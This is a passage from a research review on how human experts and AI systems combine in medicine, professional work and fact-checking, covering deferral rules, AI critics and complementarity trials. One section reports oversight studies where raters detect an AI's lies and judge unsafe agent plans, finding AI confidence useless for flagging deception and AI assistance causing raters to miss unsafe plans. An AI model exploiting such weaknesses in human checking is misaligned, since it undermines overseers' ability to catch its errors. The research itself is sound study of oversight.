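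The other mistake, which Amin and colleagues model, is treating the AI's reading as independent of the radiologist's when both rely on the same image. If the same faint shadow leads the radiologist and the AI each to put the probability of disease at 60%, she should stay at 60%. Counting the shadow twice raises her estimate to 69%, and she may report a disease that she would otherwise have rightly left out.

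Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who only underweights the AI still benefits from its help, but double counting can make her decisions worse than they would be without it. They calculate that, as long as radiologists make these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Many more cases should go to the two together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

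This AI gave probabilities without reasons, so a chatbot that explains its reading might lead to different mistakes. The average also hides differences between people. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, warned that giving AI to every physician could help some and harm others, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

A formula can combine the expert's judgment with the AI's estimate so that the expert doesn't have to. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test on 100 pregnancies. In half of them, the fetus was missing the corpus callosum, the structure that joins the two halves of the brain. Clinicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence score, and a program averaged their confidence with the AI's estimated probability. The program weighted the two equally for senior clinicians but gave the AI 70%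 of the weight for junior ones.

Senior clinicians combined with the AI scored 98.1%, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone and 97% for the AI alone. It is rare in medicine for the combination to beat both, but the margin over the AI is about one case in 100. The comparison is also inexact because the AI's figure is an average across several sets of images.

### Trials that didn't score the AI alone

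Many trials compare professionals with and without AI but don't test AI alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and one without. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

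The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE for 46.7% of patients and the one made without it for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Assessments made with AMIE lacked important content in 17.8% of cases, compared with 37.4% for those made without it.

The cardiologists evidently corrected some of AMIE's mistakes. In one case, AMIE reported a heart abnormality that was not in the imaging reports, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it treated two different measurements of the heart's pumping as a contradiction, but the cardiologist found in the patient's chart that the patient had been treated between the tests. Since the specialists did not rate AMIE's own assessments alongside the cardiologists', the trial can't show whether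 such corrections outweighed any harm from rejecting AMIE's good advice.

Strong evidence that AI helps doctors in real care comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

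The Swedish trial doesn't test whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, because in no group did the AI alone decide which women to call back for more tests. The AI alone might have found more cancers, fewer, or the same number with more false alarms. For a health service that will keep its radiologists either way, the trial still answers the question of whether to give them this tool.

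*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should focus on whether physicians with AI do better than physicians alone, partly because regulations require human oversight. But hospitals also need to know whether a doctor's review improves on the AI alone, so they can decide which cases doctors should review in their limited time.

### Tests that left out doctors with AI

Some of the best-known recent comparisons don't test doctors working with AI. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 test of clinical tasks, compares AI with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics for scoring the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and the physicians' replies scored 43.7. GPT-5.4, the model behind the product,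 scored 48.1 without the clinical tools.

OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own product on it. It deliberately included many conversations that its recent models had handled poorly, which should have lowered their scores. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics can reward a reply for covering more points, so a busy physician's short, correct reply may score lower. The 15-point gap therefore doesn't show how much more often the physicians would have harmed a patient. OpenAI describes the product as support for clinicians, but these scores don't measure how well clinicians do with that support.

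Microsoft's study in *Science*, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), also compares AI alone with physicians alone. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that ask about a simulated patient, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

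The result depends partly on which doctors the AI is compared with. In an earlier version of the study, the company compared MAI-DxO with 21 generalists who had no search engine, textbooks or colleagues to consult. They diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Even with reference materials, generalists working alone would not represent usual care. Such cases normally go to specialists or medical teams, whom the study left out, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

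Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases. The team of agents added only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of testing by about $3,000 per case. Physicians with access to plain GPT-5 might have closed much of the gap, as they did in other trials, but the study didn't test this.

### Reviewing a model's draft outside medicine

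For other professions, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured experts alone and AI alone in *GDPval*, then calculated how fast the two might be together. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, written by people who had worked at places such as law firms, banks, hospitals and newsrooms. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

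The researchers then imagined an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task herself if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 - w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert takes to review its draft, H is the time the expert takes to do the task alone, and w is the chance that the draft is good enough. The researchers set w to the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft.

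GPT-5's drafts won 39% of the time, and each took about 4.5 minutes to generate. The expert spends 109 minutes reviewing a draft and, in the other 61% of cases, another 404 minutes doing the task herself. Her expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes her 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. GPT-4o's drafts won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would slow her down to about 464 minutes. With these review times, requesting a draft saves time only if the draft has at least about a 28% chance of being good enough.

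An expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one passed. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that this would make her 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5 and reduce the cost by a factor of 1.63. But the estimate uses the model's average success rate for every task. If some tasks are beyond the model, the expert could keep reviewing drafts without ever getting one that passes. On the other hand, the formula is too pessimistic about failed drafts, because it counts the time to do the whole task even if she could repair the draft in ten minutes.

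Better models would save more time, but the expert would still need 109 minutes to review each draft. Even if every draft were good enough, she would be only about three and a half times as fast as she is alone, while the AI alone would finish in under five minutes. Nearly all the time would be spent on checking, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on how many serious errors she caught.

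GDPval's estimates aren't enough to answer that question, because they assume that the expert always knows which drafts are good enough. But the professionals who graded the work agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The estimates also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Graders who reviewed GPT-5's losing answers rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A review that rarely improves an ordinary report could still be worth the time if it reliably catches such mistakes.

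### What simulated cases leave out

Goh and colleagues gave physicians and GPT-4 the same written cases, which clinicians had already summarised. They note that the cases therefore did not test the ability to question and examine a patient and decide which findings to include, which is much of a doctor's work. A language model probably finds it easier to work from a summary than from a conversation with a frightened patient who mentions the important symptom last.

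Simulated consultations restore only part of this work. The Madrid physicians had to decide what to ask, but they could not see a patient's colour or feel for a lump. When they requested an examination, the simulator gave a prepared result. MAI-DxO also has to ask for information, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that when the patient's record contains no answer, the simulation may generate one. In a real clinic, the doctor has to decide whether to wait for a missing result.

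The records can be wrong too. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases in the collection that Microsoft used and corrected the official diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed cases contain similar errors, a correct diagnosis by a doctor or an AI could be marked wrong.

Missing context can also hurt an AI that does well on complete cases. AMIE misread the two heart measurements because it didn't have the dates of the tests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for GDPval tasks to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out what context it needed. A professional can often fill such gaps by asking a colleague or remembering what the client wanted last time.

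Most of these tests use unusually hard cases. The Madrid physicians gained 44 percentage points from AI on the hardest quarter of cases but lost 8 on the easiest quarter. Chance probably exaggerates both figures, because the researchers counted a case as hard if physicians had often got it wrong without AI. Some of those cases would have looked easier on another try. But if AI helps mainly with hard cases, the average benefit would be smaller in an ordinary practice, where most patients have common problems.

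Doctors aren't responsible for the outcome of a simulated case, but with a real patient, a doctor who rejects a correct AI warning or accepts a wrong one may have to explain the decision to a family or a court. That could make doctors check the AI's advice more carefully, or follow it because disagreeing seems harder to defend. Real doctors also have to decide when an unlikely but dangerous disease justifies a painful test, and a score for naming the right diagnosis doesn't measure how well they do that.

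Some evidence suggests that AI's lead shrinks as tests become more realistic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (2026), which covers 4,609 studies. Language models did better than people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models weaker than today's, so the figure is probably out of date, but the effect of realism may remain.

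Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who consent will use it alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The test would include real patients and the gaps in their information. But to find out whether doctors and MAI-DxO do better together, the hospital would also need a group of doctors who see its advice before they decide.

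## How can work be divided so that people correct an AI's mistakes?

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they see the cases it gets wrong and judge them independently enough to notice the errors. Some human-in-the-loop designs, such as active learning and deferral, determine which cases people see. Others change what people see with each case, such as by adding an AI's critique, offering several candidate answers, or splitting the task into parts. A mixture of these methods beat the AI alone by 3.6 percentage points in one experiment with online raters, but the gain nearly disappeared in two later ones.

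### Choosing which cases people judge

In active learning, engineers train a model on a few labelled examples and run it on a large unlabelled set. People label the examples about which the model is least certain, the engineers retrain it, and the cycle repeats. For example, if the model gives one reply a 97% chance of being safe and another a 52% chance, a physician labels the second. Her label will probably change the model more than a label on the first would, because the model was almost evenly split on the second. But she doesn't see the first reply, so she can't correct the model if that reply is dangerous.

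Deferral also relies on uncertainty, but the person's answer replaces the AI's answer in that case instead of training the model. A system should defer when

(p_person - p_AI) × L > c

Here p_person and p_AI are the chances that the person and the AI are right, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and c is the loss from asking.

A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind provides real numbers for this rule. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers used its most common verdict as its answer and the share of verdicts matching that answer as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%.

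The AI's confidence in its verdict was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these and the raters' majority on 71.3%, so asking people raises the chance of a right verdict by 10.8 points. The raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. If raters earn $15 an hour, asking them costs about $3.30 per sentence, which is worthwhile if a wrong verdict would cost more than about $30. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the raters about 82%, so asking people about those would make the verdicts worse.

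Deferring the 280 sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences.

The burden of asking an expert also depends on how busy the experts are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has to share a limited number of experts among its cases while learning how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence. The system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers to experts, so if the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of rash and the system never defers those cases, the mistake may go unnoticed.

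Sometimes neither the AI nor the expert has enough information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets medical models ask for missing facts as well as decide or defer. If a parent hasn't given a baby's age, for example, the chatbot should ask for it, since a doctor would have to ask the same question. The paper uses invented cases, and it counts every deferral as no decision because there is no clinically validated standard for when deferring is right. It therefore can't show whether the model would use doctors' time well.

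### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They compared nine forms of assistance with an unassisted baseline, using different raters for each. Some raters saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw quotations it had selected from web pages, its reasoning, verdict, confidence, or some combination of these. One group saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts.

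Only the search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. On sentences where the AI's verdict was right, raters with this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, scoring 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Raters who saw only the quotations could use the AI's research without being led to its conclusion.

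Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when a majority vote of raters with this evidence decided the 280 sentences. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since this round came later and raters from earlier rounds could join it. By the next round, the accuracy of individual raters without assistance on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Deferral still helped, with accuracy reaching 90.3%, but the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore hinder them a few months later, so engineers have to keep testing it.

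### Why the gain stayed out of reach

Rishub Jain also helped lead two studies that extended this work to more tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues used questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority vote of online raters was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3%. The gain over GPT-5-mini alone was about four of the 952 test questions, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a real effect that small.

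The raters were so much weaker than the AI that it rarely made sense to ask them. The system used the AI's answer on at least 93% of the questions. A fairer test would use people and an AI of similar ability.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues compared human raters with Claude Sonnet on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting an AI's lies and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and committees of three raters were right on 62.5%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 78.0%.

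Pairing an AI with people could also raise scores more than pairing it with a second AI. On the items kept for testing, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%. Always choosing correctly between one of these models and the human committees would have scored at least 78.1%, whichever model was used.

A real system has to choose between the human and the AI without knowing the correct answers. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of human answers, each with several rules for choosing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the system scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

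The main obstacle was that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Suppose an AI reports 65% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which answers to check. Engineers therefore also need to know how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for the level of agreement among the human raters. On the deception tasks that Yuzheng Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence did no better than guessing. Using confidence to decide which answers people check would therefore be least useful for catching deception, where developers may most want a human check.

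The help raters received created another obstacle. In one condition of Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but no indication of how confident it was in each. In another, Gemini divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was highly confident in, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
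| AI errors that people got right, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| AI errors that people got right, subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |

When raters saw candidate answers, the number of cases that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from about 500 to about 280. Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters did better on the cases Sonnet got right. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. On unsafe plans from AI agents, where a missed error could be dangerous, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

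Raters rarely recognised a right answer that the AI had ranked second or third, which limits how much a list of candidate answers can help them correct its mistakes. On a test of lie detection, raters who chose from such a list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when the top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right. This was worse than chance, so the AI's wrong answers were evidently persuasive even without a label showing which answer it preferred.

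Yuzheng Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed raters two candidate answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Splitting a task can leave the important question out of the person's share of the work. When Shi and colleagues used a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In Yuzheng Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini broke conversations into questions about their subject, such as gardening, but none of the questions covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This method didn't help at all with deception.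 It seemed to help with long documents and factual questions, which divide more naturally, but the test had only 122 questions in total.

These results don't rule out better assistance. Shi and colleagues' assistants couldn't search the web, but the AI they were compared with could on two of the eight question sets. The researchers also warn that their comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the change.

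### AI critics of code, in 2024 and since

A critic is an AI that points out possible faults in an answer before a person rates it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could check whether a critique had found them.

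CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of unassisted contractors and about as thorough as CriticGPT's, but with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. These contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms.

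McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to choose which answers people should recheck, which is close to active learning. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The comparison can't show whether CriticGPT found worse answers, explained their faults better, or both.

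The 2024 experiment used short pieces of code and never tested whether critiques led to a better chatbot. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe what OpenAI built next. They write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor can read a whole codebase and run the code. They trained it to report fewer problems with fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It should show a comment only if this value is positive:

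P(correct) × saving - cost of checking - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a tool's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 70% chance of being correct saves an average of 42 - 10 - 4.5 = 27.5 minutes. One with a 20% chance averages 12 - 10 - 12 = -10 minutes, so the tool should leave it out. With these numbers, a comment needs at least a one-in-three chance of being correct. A checker that only scores code during training can flag less likely bugs, since nobody has to read its false alarms.

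At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. By October 2025, the tool was also reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but Trębacz and colleagues didn't compare programmers who used the tool with the tool alone. They also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

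Developers who test an AI critic should check its objections one at a time, because a critic that exaggerates minor faults can get the same overall score as one that misses a flaw any specialist would catch. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed whether each criticism in a review of a scientific paper was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

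Experts can also act as the critics, as the finance professionals did for Ling and colleagues. The researchers estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one such briefing from scratch, but a few minutes to critique a set of drafts.

### Experts in place of online raters

All the human judgements in the three linked studies came from raters on an online platform, so the studies don't show what domain experts would add. Jain and colleagues screened their raters for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues point out that the results could be very different with experts, particularly on advanced science questions. A physician might correct many medical errors that online raters miss and be harder to mislead with a confident explanation.

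A small study in *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to answering the question. Dong, Lin and Lee recruited 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as the use of examples. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could change their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and they agreed with each other more.

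The AI probably helped less than this improvement suggests. No group rescored the videos without it, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researcher who decided the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used the teachers' own first scores as the standard instead, the average error fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones to see whether the teachers would notice. The teachers disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they seldom changed their own scores, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). A system that recorded only the final scores would therefore lose much of what the teachers noticed about the AI.

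The AI caught at least one mistake that all 12 participants missed. A biology video placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, but a cell copies its DNA before meiosis begins. One participant admitted not knowing enough to judge this. The participants had teaching experience but were not experts in every subject the videos taught, so a developer would have needed a biologist for that question.

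Experts may need different help than online raters do. The doctors in the kidney trial often rejected good advice from GPT-5, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters too readily accepted the AI's mistakes. Hiding the AI's verdict could therefore protect online raters but deprive doctors of corrections they need, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

Better evidence on deferral to experts comes from radiology, though it concerns diagnosis rather than rating AI outputs. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used existing readings of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had made with and without an AI's predictions. They trained a program to decide whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's help should assess each possible finding.

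| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Deferral between the AI and radiologists alone | 92.0% |
| Deferral among all three options | 97.5% |

The three-way system sent about 38% of cases to radiologists. It did just as well when it was given only the disease in question and nothing about the individual image. It therefore seems to have learned which reader to rely on for each disease. This may be easier than predicting which individual answers are wrong, and a hospital could check such a rule against its own records.

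Further studies need to confirm the size of the gain. Sun and colleagues pooled several radiologists' readings into one, so they did not test the program with a single doctor, who might be tired or inexperienced. The 97.5% is also the best result from many versions of the program on a small set of images. The three-way system also did well on two larger sets, but the researchers had to simulate both the AI's predictions and the readings by radiologists using AI.

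### What engineers build and what experts see

Each design needs different software and a different screen for the expert. The last column is partly inferred because most of the direct tests used online raters.

| Design | What engineers must build | What experts should see |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | A measure of uncertainty, a labelling queue and regular retraining | The case, without the model's guess |
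| Deferral | Estimates of the AI's and the experts' accuracy on each kind of case, and a rule that allows for the experts' workload | The case and the relevant evidence, with any AI verdict held back until they have judged it |
| AI critique | A critic tested on known errors, with a limit on false alarms | Each objection beside the passage it concerns, with a way to reject it |
| Several candidate answers | A way to produce answers that really differ | Evidence for and against each answer, and the option to reject them all |
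| Splitting a task | A division that keeps the original question, and a way to recombine the parts | The whole task as well as their own part, with the important parts left blank |

It can make sense to split a task by what each expert knows. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), mathematicians who knew the research questions checked proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, and a specialist checked those written in the proof language Lean. AI models supplied summaries and a review that connected the files in each submission, but people evaluated the proofs and code in full. When people and the AI graders disagreed, the people were more often the stricter ones.

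Experts who already have an AI's recommendation may benefit most from seeing information it left out. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to find this information. One of their systems takes another AI's estimate of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, then searches the radiologist's written report for findings that would improve on the estimate. Training rewards the model only for findings that lead to a better decision than the estimate alone.

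Guo and colleagues tested the same method with 232 online raters, who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All the raters saw a recommendation based on one group of people's opinions. They were right 60.9% of the time when they also saw what the recommendation had missed, 49.8% with the recommendation alone, and 48.2% when they also saw another model's prediction. In interviews, two physicians who reviewed the heart findings said most were relevant, though one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The study did not measure whether the findings improved the physicians' diagnoses.

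In breast screening, an AI can check experts' decisions without influencing their first judgement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a service in which two people read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decide not to recall a woman but the AI recommends recall, two or three senior readers review the mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. The AI therefore can't lead the first readers to drop a correct recall, and the extra work is limited to cases where only the AI recommends recall. But this design saves no time on the first readings, and it can't remove the first readers' false alarms.

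Other screening designs save more work but involve less checking. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that the most common design replaces one of the two radiologists with AI and has another specialist settle disagreements. In some other designs, the AI clears the lowest-risk scans by itself, which removed 20% to 70% of scans from the radiologists' workload. Engineers would need to send radiologists a random sample of the cleared scans, or the clinic might learn of a missed cancer only when the woman developed symptoms.

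*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) explains that a clinic using a deferral rule would have to set the threshold before use, check it as the mix of patients changes, and decide who reviews the deferred cases. The paper measures how often its model chooses the same drugs as the treating physician. The physician's choice can depend on which drugs are available and affordable, so the model may learn to recommend what physicians prescribe during a local shortage as if it were the best treatment. A specialist who reviews a deferred case therefore needs to see the prescribing rule behind the recommendation and know whether the shortage still exists.
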